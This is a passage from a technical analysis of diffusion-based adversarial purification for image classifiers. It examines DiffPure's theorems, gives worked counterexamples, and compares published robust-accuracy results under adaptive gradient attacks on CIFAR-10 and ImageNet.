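with c(t) = α(t*)(1−α(t)) / (√α(t)·(1−α(t*))).

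At t = t*, the coefficient c(t) equals √α(t*), so the mixture is exactly the noisy attacked image. At t = 0, c(t) is zero and the perturbation is gone. This schedule is chosen so that δ cancels out of the reverse-step formula, because a purifier in use is never given δ separately.

An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε. ADBM's network learns to predict ε plus a scaled copy of δ, and subtracts both. At t* = 0.1, the δ term adds at most 0.18 to a target whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 (own arithmetic). The fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

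In the Gaussian example, training the network on attacked images could remove the shift even along the direction in which clean images vary widely. If the attack shifts every image by the same Δ, the network can learn Δ and subtract it. But it cannot subtract a shift that varies from image to image and cannot be inferred from the noisy image.

Li and colleagues tested both purifiers on CIFAR-10 with five deterministic denoising steps. Their attack took 200 gradient steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs of the defence. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the robust accuracies have standard deviations of about one to two points.

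| Purifier | No attack | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | ℓ1 of 12 | ℓ2 of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

ADBM does better under all three budgets, although its training used only ℓ∞ perturbations. So the mismatch measurably lowers accuracy, or at least training against it helps. But the ℓ∞ attack lowers DiffPure's accuracy by about 50 points, and the new training recovers only 5.5 of them. The other 45 or so may also come partly from the mismatch, because the attacker adapts to the new purifier, which creates a new q.

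How the training perturbations are made also matters. When Li and colleagues computed them without the classifier, training the denoiser on perturbed images brought little improvement. The average over the three budgets was 50.1%, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure and 53.5% for the full method.

The ADBM paper also proves that, for a single deterministic denoising step, the expected squared distance between ADBM's output and the clean original is at most a constant times the training loss. A loss of zero would thus mean perfect recovery. But the loss cannot reach zero if different clean images can produce the same noisy image, because no network can then tell which one was the original. The best it can do is return the posterior mean, and the remaining error is the posterior variance. A second theorem states that, with infinitely many reverse steps, ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to return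 a non-adversarial image, but it does not quantify the difference.

### What Theorem 3.2 guarantees

Nie and colleagues do make a claim about individual pictures, in DiffPure's second theorem. It assumes that the learned score never exceeds some length, ‖s(x,t)‖ ≤ ½C_s. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the purified image x̂ and the clean original x satisfy

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C_η + γ·C_s,

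where γ = ½∫₀^t* β(t) dt, and

C_η = √( 2d + 4√(d·ln(1/η)) + 4·ln(1/η) )

for images with d colour values.

The three terms come from the perturbation, the noise and the score. The first is the full size of the perturbation, as if purification removed none of it. The second includes the noise added in both the forward and reverse processes, again as if the denoiser removed none. The third covers the worst case, in which the denoiser pushes the image steadily in the wrong direction.

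For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. At t* = 0.1, γ is 0.055, and C_η is 80.9 for 95% confidence. The noise term is then about 27.5, while the longest perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is 3.48 (own arithmetic, with pixel values from −1 to 1). So even without the score term, the theorem allows the purified image to be almost nine times as far from the original as the attacked image was.

The score term is far worse. If clean images hardly vary along most directions, the score of a noisy image mainly points back along the noise, and its typical length is √d divided by the noise's standard deviation. This length is about 170 at t = 0.1 and about 5,300 at t = 0.001, where the noise is very weak. A network that estimates the score well must produce vectors this long, so C_s is at least 10,600 and the score term at least 580. An all-black and an all-white picture are only 111 apart, so the bound excludes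 no possible output (own arithmetic). If real images lie on an exactly thin set, the true score grows without limit as t approaches 0, and no finite C_s can hold for an accurate network.

A tighter proof could lower these numbers, but the bound has a separate problem. Its noise and score terms both grow with t*, so it is smallest at t* = 0, where it equals ‖δ‖ because the purifier returns the attacked image unchanged. Nie and colleagues point out this case. For any larger t*, the bound exceeds ‖δ‖, so it cannot show that purification removes the perturbation, as Li and colleagues observe.

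### Measured distances to the original

In a caption to pictures of faces, Nie and colleagues write that the purified images "match the clean images". Yuezhang and Wei tested this on CIFAR-10. They attacked images under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and purified them with the usual 100 noising and 100 denoising steps. They then measured each image's distance from its original and its structural similarity, a score of perceived likeness that equals 1 for identical pictures. In the averages below, pixel values run from 0 to 1, DDPM is the standard random sampler, the reverse-only variant skips the added noise at the start, and DDIM denoises deterministically.

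| Purifier | ℓ2 distance, attacked | ℓ2 distance, purified | Similarity, attacked | Similarity, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 | 3.641 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 | 3.078 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

Purification more than triples the distance with DDPM and raises it by a factor of more than 2.5 with the other two samplers. The denoiser does remove noise. With DDPM, the reverse process reduces the distance from about 9.0 after the forward process to 3.6, but this is still above its value before purification. On ImageNet, the distance similarly increases from 3.5 to 17.7 at 150 steps.

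Almost none of the final distance comes from the attack. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced the perturbation with random noise of about the same length, 1.004, the purified images ended 3.598 from the originals, about as far as the attacked ones. Purification brought images closer to the original only when the added noise was much larger. Noise of length 4.0 led to a final distance of 3.8, and noise of length 16.1 to a distance of 9.3. A purifier that draws from a posterior would behave this way, because its own randomness moves every image by some minimum amount, and purification can reduce the distance only if the perturbation is larger than that.

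The measured distances therefore refute the claim that purified images match their originals, at least for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these noise levels. Pixel distances cannot test the distribution-level claim, because Theorem 3.1 and the inequality for the reverse process compare populations of images. Both would hold for a purifier that replaced each photograph of a dog with another photograph of a dog. But a defender who relies only on the population claim gives up the most intuitive reason to expect the right label, which is that the classifier receives nearly the same picture as before the attack.

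*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how small changes to an input affect the purified image. Wang and colleagues purified an image and five copies of it with random changes of 16/255 per colour value, averaged ten runs for each, and mapped where the purified copies differed from the purified image. If purification cancelled the changes, the differences would be close to zero, but this was true in relatively few places. More often, the output moved in the same direction for all five copies, although the input had moved up in some and down in others. They conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation, and usually smooths or redirects it.

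This agrees with the distance measurements but is weaker evidence. The conclusion comes from inspecting the maps by eye, without counting the regions. The maps also compare purified outputs with each other, so they do not show how far any output is from the original picture. Chance could explain part of the pattern. All five comparisons for a random purifier share one baseline average, so if that average is too low at some pixel, all five copies seem to have moved up. For a purifier whose output did not depend on the changes at all, the five copies would seem to move in the same direction at a third of all locations, before the study's threshold of 2/255 filters out small differences (own arithmetic).

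Yuezhang and Wei tested the population claim separately, using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the mean and covariance of features that a neural network extracts from them. Purification reduced the FID between attacked and clean images, as premise 3 predicts. FID is a crude substitute for KL divergence, because two populations can have the same feature mean and covariance and still differ in other ways.

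Distance from the clean population is also a poor guide to robustness. Increasing the reverse-only purifier's denoising steps from 20 to 150 raised the FID from 0.150 to 0.201, so the purified images moved further from the clean population. But robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0% when the attacker and defence used the same noise.

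## Why a realistic image need not be a correctly classified one

Theorem 3.1 compares two populations of images, but accuracy depends on whether each image matches the label of the photograph it came from. A purifier can make the two populations equal and still return images that do not match their labels. Premises 1 to 3 therefore do not establish the conclusion, even if they hold perfectly. Everything about labels has to come from premises 4 and 5.

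### Two cases with zero divergence

A purifier could discard its input and return a fresh sample from the clean distribution p. Its outputs would have the distribution p whether or not anyone attacked the input, so the divergence between purified and clean images would be zero. Every output would be realistic, and a good classifier would correctly recognise what it shows. But the output would be unrelated to the input, so with ten equally common classes, the classifier's answer would match the original label 10% of the time. DiffPure becomes this purifier at t* = 1, where a diffusion model generates a new image from noise, as Chen and Lu (2025) note in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*.

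A defender would notice this failure without any attack, because accuracy on clean images is also 10%. In a second case, accuracy on clean images is perfect. The clean images are points spread evenly around a circle, which is divided into 100 equal sectors with labels that alternate between "dog" and "lorry". The classifier labels each point correctly by its sector. An attack rotates every point by one sector, which on a circle of radius 1 is a move of only 0.063 (own arithmetic). The rotated points are still spread evenly, so q equals p and the KL divergence is zero at every t. But each point keeps its original label and now lies in a sector with the other label, so the classifier gets every point wrong.

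No purifier can fix this. The purifier and classifier receive the same population of points whether or not the points have been attacked, but the attack reverses the correct label at every point. For any purifier and classifier, the accuracies on clean and attacked points therefore add up to 100%.

One can object that the rotation also changes the true label, since a point in a lorry sector is a lorry. An adversarial perturbation has to leave the original label correct. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) includes this requirement in its definition for realistic images. The classifier must give a wrong answer while the original label y is still the most probable one for the changed image. By that standard the rotation is not an adversarial attack.

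The objection is correct about the circle, but it relies on an assumption about labels that is not in Theorem 3.1. It also covers only the attack, and the purifier can create the same mismatch by itself. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example of how this happens in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. One population is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 in its upper half and label 0 in its lower half. The other is uniform between 1 and 2, with the labels reversed. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere classifies every point in both populations correctly.

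A map now adds 1 to negative numbers and subtracts 1 from positive ones, without changing any labels. Both populations become uniform between 0 and 1, so the divergence between them is zero, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any classifier's error rates on the two populations therefore add up to 100%. A single rule was correct for both populations before the map, but making their distributions equal erased the difference that the rule relied on.

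### A bound with three terms

What would have to be true for closeness to give correct labels? Let f(x) be the label that a careful person would give image x, with "nothing recognisable" as one of the options, and let h(x) be the classifier's answer. Let x̂ be the purified version of the attacked copy of x, and r the distribution of x̂, as before. If the classifier's answer h(x̂) differs from the original label f(x), then either the classifier is wrong about what the purified image shows, or the purified image shows something else than the original. Therefore

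P(h(x̂) ≠ f(x)) ≤ P(h(x̂) ≠ f(x̂)) + P(f(x̂) ≠ f(x)).

Call the set of images on which h and f disagree the error set E. It contains a share p(E) of clean images, which is the classifier's ordinary error rate, and a share r(E) of purified ones. Since "the image lies in E" is an event, its probabilities under p and r can differ by at most the total variation between them. This gives

error under attack ≤ p(E) + TV(p, r) + P(f(x̂) ≠ f(x)).

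The classifier's error under attack is at most its error on clean images, plus the total variation distance between the distributions of purified and clean images, plus the probability that purification changes what the image shows.

For the purifier that returns fresh samples, the clean error and the total variation can both be zero, yet the returned image belongs to a different class from the original 90% of the time. For the rotated circle without purification, the class always changes. If the class never changed and the purified images had exactly the distribution p, the error under attack would equal the clean error. Closeness to p therefore gives correct labels when the attack and the purifier together preserve the class.

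Contraction reduces only the total variation term in the bound. The clean error depends on the classifier, not on t*, and the probability of a changed label tends to rise with t*. Accuracy on purified images that were never attacked suggests how large this probability might be. Yuezhang and Wei found that purifying 1,000 such images from CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to about 86%. A perfect denoiser would return clean images with distribution p, so under the bound, changed labels would account for the whole drop of about nine points. With a learned denoiser, some of the drop may come from outputs that are not quite realistic.

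Bounds of this form come from domain adaptation, the study of how a classifier trained on data from one source performs on data from another. The field's standard reference is *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that this result bounds the error on the new data by the sum of the error on the old data, a discrepancy between the two distributions, and a term for how well a single classifier can do on both. In the rotated circle example, no single classifier does well on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also concludes that even zero divergence between the two input distributions may not be enough to ensure low error on the new data, as the counterexamples show.

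To account for labels, Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, uses total variation, as above, and adds the average difference between the two labelling rules. Ben-David and colleagues' bound, as Zhao and colleagues present it, replaces total variation with a smaller distance that counts only events the available classifiers can express. Purification has a single fixed classifier, so the only event that matters is whether an image lies in E. This helps the defender if r differs from p in ways that do not affect the classifier. But an attacker also need not change the population much, as long as the change brings images into E.

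Training on more clean images does not establish whether an attacked image keeps its correct label after purification. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that two problems can look identical in the training data but require different answers on new data, so a learner that has only the training data cannot guarantee low error on both. DiffPure's diffusion model and classifier both learn only from clean images, so their training losses contain no information about which labels attacked images receive after purification.

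### How little divergence an attacker needs

Suppose that labels are safe and the classifier errs on 5% of clean images. How far from p does the purified population have to be before the classifier errs on half of it? The cheapest way to increase the share of images in E is to draw more often from E and less often from the rest, without changing the proportions inside either group. If a share e of purified images lies in E, and c is the clean error, the divergence is

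KL(r‖p) = e·ln(e/c) + (1−e)·ln((1−e)/(1−c)).

The table gives the smallest possible divergence for c = 5%, in both orders (own arithmetic).

| Classifier's error on purified images | KL(purified‖clean), nats | KL(clean‖purified), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 100% | 3.0 | infinite |

Moving every purified image into the error set E thus requires a KL(purified‖clean) of only ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, and moving half of them there requires 0.83. Theorem 3.1 uses KL(clean‖purified), for which moving half requires 0.49. The last row is infinite for this divergence because no purified image lies outside E, where 95% of clean images are. The two divergences are equal at 95% error.

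In these worst cases every purified image is an ordinary image from the clean population, so an observer who looked at them one by one would find nothing wrong. The classifier fails because the normally rare images that it gets wrong have become common. Ordinary test accuracy therefore supports premise 4 only as an average over p. It does not show that a classifier handles whichever realistic images an attacker steers it towards.

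These divergences are small compared with the 52 nats that separate a CIFAR-10 image from its full-budget attacked copy at t* = 0.1. The divergence between populations of images may be much lower than 52 nats, but it would have to be very low to rule out serious harm. DiffPure's error of about 53% under Lee and Kim's attack is compatible with a purified population only 0.55 nats from the clean one, even if no label changed. A smaller divergence is enough to fool a less accurate classifier. The standard ImageNet classifier that Yuezhang and Wei used is right 76.5% of the time, so moving all purified images into its error set requires a KL(purified‖clean) of 1.4 nats, and moving half of them requires 0.17 nats (own arithmetic).

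The table gives the smallest divergence each failure requires, so it shows which failures a given divergence cannot rule out. For an attack to succeed, the attacker also has to reach the error set with a perturbation inside the budget, and the purifier has to leave the image in that set.

What divergence would be low enough? Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation in terms of KL divergence:

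TV ≤ √(KL/2).

A KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats limits the increase in any classifier's error to five percentage points. Above 2 nats, the right-hand side of the inequality exceeds 1 and the inequality is useless. A defender who knows that the clean error is 5% can get a better limit from the table, which shows that an increase to 10% requires at least 0.017 nats in the theorem's order. Denoising with an exact score cannot increase the divergence, so reaching 0.017 nats at t* would be enough. For perturbations that use the full ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, the upper bound from single images falls to this level at about t = 0.76, where an image keeps 5% of its contrast (own arithmetic).

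For some attacks, the guarantee is useful at ordinary noise levels even though purification removes little of the perturbation. In the earlier Gaussian example, purification left 90% of the shift along the wide direction, but the KL divergence between the two populations was only 0.004 nats afterward. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.045, and the exact value is 0.036. A classifier with a 5% clean error would therefore err on at most 8.6% of the purified images, provided the shift changes no labels (own arithmetic).

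### Distance to the clean population and measured robustness

Under what Yuezhang and Wei call the distribution-alignment hypothesis, purification works by bringing attacked images closer to the clean distribution. If that were true, purifiers that bring them closer should be more robust. Yuezhang and Wei found that purification lowers the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) to clean images, which fits the hypothesis. The next table combines the FID after purification with robust accuracy when attacker and defence used the same noise, for three purifiers and five numbers of denoising steps on CIFAR-10.

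| Steps | DDPM: FID | DDPM: accuracy | Reverse-only: FID | Reverse-only: accuracy | DDIM: FID | DDIM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.1% | 0.192 | 0.6% | 0.253 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.198 | 1.0% | 0.150 | 3.5% | 0.225 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.154 | 8.6% | 0.161 | 18.5% | 0.179 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.140 | 23.7% | 0.184 | 34.9% | 0.145 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.139 | 35.3% | 0.201 | 43.0% | 0.148 | 15.6% |

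Across the fifteen settings, FID does not consistently rise or fall with robustness. The most robust setting, reverse-only with 150 steps, has one of the highest FIDs. At 100 steps, DDPM and DDIM produce images almost equally close to the clean ones by FID, but accuracy is more than twice as high with DDPM. Going from 100 to 150 steps with DDPM raises accuracy by almost 12 points but barely changes the FID.

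For DDPM and DDIM alone, however, ranking the ten settings by FID gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Including the reverse-only purifier lowers the correlation to 0.62 (own arithmetic). Even the higher correlation is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because more denoising steps could improve FID and accuracy independently.

The FID is a crude substitute for the KL divergence in Theorem 3.1, and Yuezhang and Wei computed it from a reduced set of 768 features because they had few attacked images. We therefore cannot infer the KL divergence from their measurements. The FID is also computed without labels, so a low FID does not show that a purifier preserves them. If a purifier turned every dog into a lorry and every lorry into a dog, and the two classes were equally common, the FID could stay the same while accuracy on both fell to zero.

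They do count against the idea that closeness explains robustness. The three-term bound allows a purifier to be far from p and still accurate, since total variation only limits how much the error can rise. For example, a purifier that replaced every image in a class with the same clear drawing, such as one dog for all dogs, would have a terrible FID but could have perfect accuracy. The reverse-only purifier may be a mild case of this. It denoises images that had no noise added, so it may smooth away real detail that the classifier does not need.

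Yuezhang and Wei also measured each image's distance from its own original using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. These features might reflect what an image shows better than pixels do. With 10 DDPM steps, purification reduced the average distance by 0.0285, but robust accuracy was 0.1%. With 150 steps, it increased the distance by 0.0330, and robust accuracy was 35.3%. So closeness to the original in these features does not explain the robustness either.

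### One purifier for many classifiers

Leaving the classifier out of the theory has a practical advantage. Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure to make no assumptions about the classifier, so one diffusion model can protect any existing classifier for the same kind of image. They tested it with three architectures, ResNet, WideResNet and ViT. An owner who replaces the classifier doesn't need to train a new purifier, whereas adversarial training has to be repeated for each classifier. The total variation between purified and clean images also limits the rise in error for every classifier, apart from any rise caused by label changes.

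The purifier has no information about where a classifier errs, and Chen and Lu argue that it can move an image from a region that the classifier handles well to one that it does not. Classifiers often learn from images with randomly altered colours, so they recognise a strawberry in an unusual shade of red. Diffusion models usually learn from unaltered images, because they are meant to generate natural ones. Theorem 3.1 holds for any two populations, including recoloured and ordinary photographs. Noise brings these two populations closer, and the denoiser then moves a recoloured photograph towards the images the denoiser was trained on, whether or not this helps the classifier. Chen and Lu report that diffusion purifiers are particularly sensitive to colour changes.

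They also measured how much purification alters ImageNet images. DiffPure's outputs had a structural similarity of 0.73 to the originals, compared with 0.93 for their own purifier, a non-diffusion model that learns to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones. They tested robustness with attacks that ignored the purifier, so the better-preserved detail does not show that their purifier would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

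### Realistic images that a classifier gets wrong

The worst case above requires realistic images that a classifier gets wrong and that are close enough to ordinary images for an attacker to reach. The usual view is that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, which suggests that attacks do not work this way. Stutz and colleagues tested this view on small images of letters, clothing and faces. One of their datasets, FONTS, consists of letters in 1,000 typefaces that a program shifts, scales and rotates, so the manifold is known exactly.

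Stutz and colleagues' results for ordinary attacks favour purification. The perturbations left the manifold at nearly a right angle. When they looked for the nearest point on the FONTS manifold with the same letter and typeface, they almost always got the original image back, so a purifier that performed this projection would have removed the attack. However, these attacks targeted a classifier without a purifier and had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

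*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a reason why attacks so easily leave the manifold. It estimates the dimension of the region that a classifier associates with a class, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary and stay in that region. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, two methods gave estimates of about 250 and 150, compared with about 10 and 24, respectively, for natural images. Real photographs hardly vary in most of these directions, and purification works well in such directions.

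But Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. They used generative models that turn a short code into an image, and changed the code instead of the pixels until the classifier erred. They used a separate model for each class so that the image would still show the same class. The changes were meaningful, such as a pullover losing its collar or a letter appearing in a bolder typeface, whereas ordinary attacks produced patterns that looked like noise. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. For datasets without a known manifold, the models only approximated it, so some of the images were not perfectly realistic.

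When Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with test error, while that of ordinary attacks hardly depended on it. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new images from the same distribution. In the bound, these examples belong to the clean error, which purification does not address.

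Later work complicates the claim that these are ordinary mistakes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) studied a classifier that judges whether a drawn curve crosses itself. The curves from its on-manifold attacks were harder to judge than typical ones, but they lay farther from the decision boundary than the curves misclassified in a random test set. An attacker can therefore find less excusable mistakes than random testing does. On-manifold examples are also not always harder to find. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones. Both results depend on how well the researchers approximated the manifold.

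Researchers have already used this weakness against an earlier purifier, DefenseGAN, which cleaned images with a generative adversarial network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that they broke it by searching for harmful images among those a generative model can produce. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) proposed keeping perturbations near the data manifold throughout an attack, where a purifier is least likely to remove them.

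## Attackers who choose the perturbation with the defence in view

An attacker who keeps perturbations near the data manifold does so after learning about the defence. Theorem 3.1 reverses this order: it fixes one attacked distribution q, then lets the noise grow. In practice the defender chooses a purification time t* first, and the attacker then picks the most harmful perturbation for that t*. An attack designed with knowledge of the whole defence, including the purifier, is called an adaptive attack.

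### One noise level for every attack

The smallest time at which KL(p_t‖q_t) drops below a tolerance ε, which Nie and colleagues infer from the theorem, depends on q. The theorem supports the statement

for every q there is a t with KL(p_t‖q_t) ≤ ε,

but a defender needs

there is a t with KL(p_t‖q_t) ≤ ε for every q within the budget.

Even when the attacker chooses q knowing the defence, adding noise cannot increase the largest divergence over all allowed q, because the divergence falls for each q. But the theorem gives no numerical limit on that maximum. The single-image bound does, because it holds for every perturbation of a given length. At t* = 0.1, however, that limit is 52 nats for the full ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, which is far too high to guarantee accuracy.

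The attacker also has no reason to maximise the divergence. The earlier Gaussian example has a thin direction (standard deviation 0.01) and a wide one (standard deviation 1). Suppose the classifier's score is ten times the thin coordinate plus the wide coordinate, and the attacker may shift every image by a length of 1. The table compares the best shift against the classifier alone with the best shift against the classifier behind an exact purifier at t* = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

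| Target of the attack | Shift along thin and wide directions | Change in score without purifier | Average change in score after purification | KL before noise (nats) | KL at t* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.995 and 0.100 | 10.05 | 0.098 | 4,950 | 4.3 |
| Purifier and classifier | 0.010 and 1.000 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The attacker who ignores the purifier puts nearly all of the shift into the thin direction, where the classifier is most sensitive, and purification then removes 99% of the effect. One who accounts for the purifier avoids that direction and does nine times as much damage to the defended classifier.

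Both divergences fall between t = 0 and t*, as the theorem requires. But the more harmful attack has the smaller divergence at t*, so a defender who tuned t* based on the divergence would have prepared for the less harmful attack. The denoiser in this example uses the exact score, so the attack does not depend on a flaw in the network.

### Perturbations made against the classifier alone

Measurements support the top row of the table. Li and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and then passed the attacked images through DiffPure. Accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.9% for unattacked images. The claim that noise washes out the perturbation is therefore close to correct for this kind of attacker.

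A purifier's accuracy can be much lower when the attacker takes the purifier into account. GDMP, a 2022 variant of DiffPure, pulls the image back towards the input while denoising it. Its developers reported about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that ignored the purifier. Lee and Kim attacked the purifier and classifier together, with a perturbation of at most 8/255, and accuracy fell to 24%.

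They also compared three versions of GDMP under a weak and a strong attack. The weak attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replaces the purifier's true gradient with that of a simpler function.

| GDMP's pull towards the input | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By pixel differences | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| By structural similarity | 74.0% | 6.9% |

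Under BPDA, the three versions look equally robust. Under the stronger attack, the version that best preserves the input's structure loses nearly all of its robustness, plausibly because a purifier that preserves an attacked input also preserves the perturbation. A developer who tested only with BPDA could have picked the worst of the three without noticing.

### How DiffPure's score fell from 71% to about 46%

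A strong adaptive attack needs a gradient, which measures how a small change to each input pixel affects the classifier's error after the image has been noised and then denoised in a hundred steps. The chain rule gives this gradient exactly, but a straightforward program has to store the intermediate results of every step, which take more memory than a graphics processor has. The defence is also random, so the gradient from one run can mislead the attacker about the next. Attackers usually deal with this by averaging the gradients of many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

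Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient in constant memory by solving a second differential equation. They used these gradients in AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, and in 2022 reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

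Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in far fewer denoising steps, so the whole calculation fits in memory and the attacker can apply the chain rule directly. This gives the exact gradient of the shorter purifier, which approximates the gradient of the real one. They also replaced AutoAttack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the error and then brings it back within the budget. They ran 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT samples each, on 512 test images as in the original evaluation.

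With the same classifier, PGD with surrogate gradients reduced robust accuracy to 46.84%. That was 27.5 points lower than PGD with adjoint gradients, which left 74.38%, and almost 17 points lower than AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, which left 63.60%. The effects of the better gradient and the choice of attack overlap, so the two differences cannot be added together. BPDA, which many earlier defenders had treated as the strongest test, left 81.45%.

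Li and colleagues removed the remaining approximation by using gradient checkpointing, which stores selected intermediate results and recomputes the rest when applying the chain rule. This takes more time but gives the gradient of the full purifier. With 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples and 512 images, they measured 45.83%.

The 46.84% and 45.83% figures belong to different classifiers, so they are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with the 51.13% that Lee and Kim obtained for the same classifier, the larger WideResNet-70-16, which is a drop of 5.3 points. They attribute the earlier overestimates to approximate gradients in some evaluations and too few attack steps or EOT samples in others. Doubling the EOT samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both within the random variation between runs. This attack had therefore probably reached its limit,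 though a different attack could still do better.

### DiffBreak and the purifier as the target

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, a paper with the earlier title *Unlocking The Potential of Adaptive Attacks on Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that such attacks act on the purifier more than on the classifier. Let x be the input, x̂ its purified version and y the correct label. The attacker tries to increase the probability of a wrong answer,

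Q(x) = ∫ P(not y | x̂) · p(x̂ | x) dx̂.

The first factor is the classifier's probability of error on a given purified image, which does not change with x. Only the second factor, the distribution of purified images, depends on x. With enough smoothness,

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(not y | x̂) · ∇p(x̂ | x) dx̂,

where both gradients are with respect to x. All of the attacker's progress thus comes from moving the purifier's output distribution towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

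Nobody can evaluate this integral directly. But when the noise is fixed, the purifier's output is a deterministic function of x, and the same gradient is the average of that function's gradients over all possible noise. EOT estimates this average with a variance inversely proportional to the number of runs. An ordinary gradient attack through the whole defence therefore already steers the purifier.

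The derivation is sound, but it doesn't support all the conclusions Kassis and colleagues draw from it. Their theorem describes the attack as modifying the score network's parameters, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. They also conclude that the attack exploits the network's imperfections and forces it to produce images from an adversarial distribution. But the identity holds for any smooth random preprocessor, including one with a perfect score. In the two-direction example, the adaptive attacker succeeds against an exact denoiser, and the purified population ends up only about 0.4 nats from the clean one (own arithmetic). So the theorem doesn't show that purified images become unrealistic.

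It also doesn't establish how far an attacker can move the outputs within a budget of 8/255, which has to be measured experimentally. If a purifier ignores its input, for example, the gradient is zero and the attacker makes no progress.

Kassis and colleagues began by correcting the gradients. They found mistakes in earlier checkpointing programs, such as a rounding mismatch in the diffusion time between the two passes of the calculation. On one CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, this mismatch alone produced a gradient error as large as the gradient itself. They think several earlier evaluations probably had the same mismatch.

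They measured a robust accuracy of 48.05% with correct gradients, ten steps of AutoAttack and 128 EOT samples. A 2025 evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which also used full gradients, had reported 62.11%. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reached 46.88% by adding extra objectives for the half-denoised images. The table lists the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
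|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint, with extra objectives | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Full | 48.05% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | Surrogate | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Full | 45.83% |

The three lowest figures for the smaller classifier lie within 1.3 points of each other. These differences mean little, because Kassis and colleagues used 256 test images, so sampling error alone is about 3 points (own arithmetic). Several groups using different attacks found roughly the same accuracy, which makes 46% to 48% a more credible estimate than any single result would be.

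### One run or many

These scores depend on how often the purifier runs on the finished adversarial image. The usual test runs it once, but the same image may be classified correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, and an attacker who can resubmit it needs only one failure. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise single-run tests for underestimating this risk. Kassis and colleagues agree and report two alternatives. In the worst-case test, the attacker wins if any of several runs fails at any step of the attack. In the majority test, the defender classifies several purified copies and takes the most common answer. The results below are for DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16.

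| Test | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 10 runs | 89.06% (one run) | 17.19% |
| Majority of 10 runs | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| Majority of 128 runs | 92.19% | 47.72% |

The fall from 89% to 17% exaggerates the perturbation's effect, because the first figure comes from a single run per image. Over ten runs, 31% of unattacked images would survive without an error if each image failed independently in 11% of runs, and 89% would survive if the same 11% of images always failed (own arithmetic). The true value lies between these figures, so part of the fall comes from giving the attacker more attempts. Repeated attempts are a real risk for a spam filter that accepts unlimited resubmissions, but a much smaller one for a system that blocks a user after a few failures.

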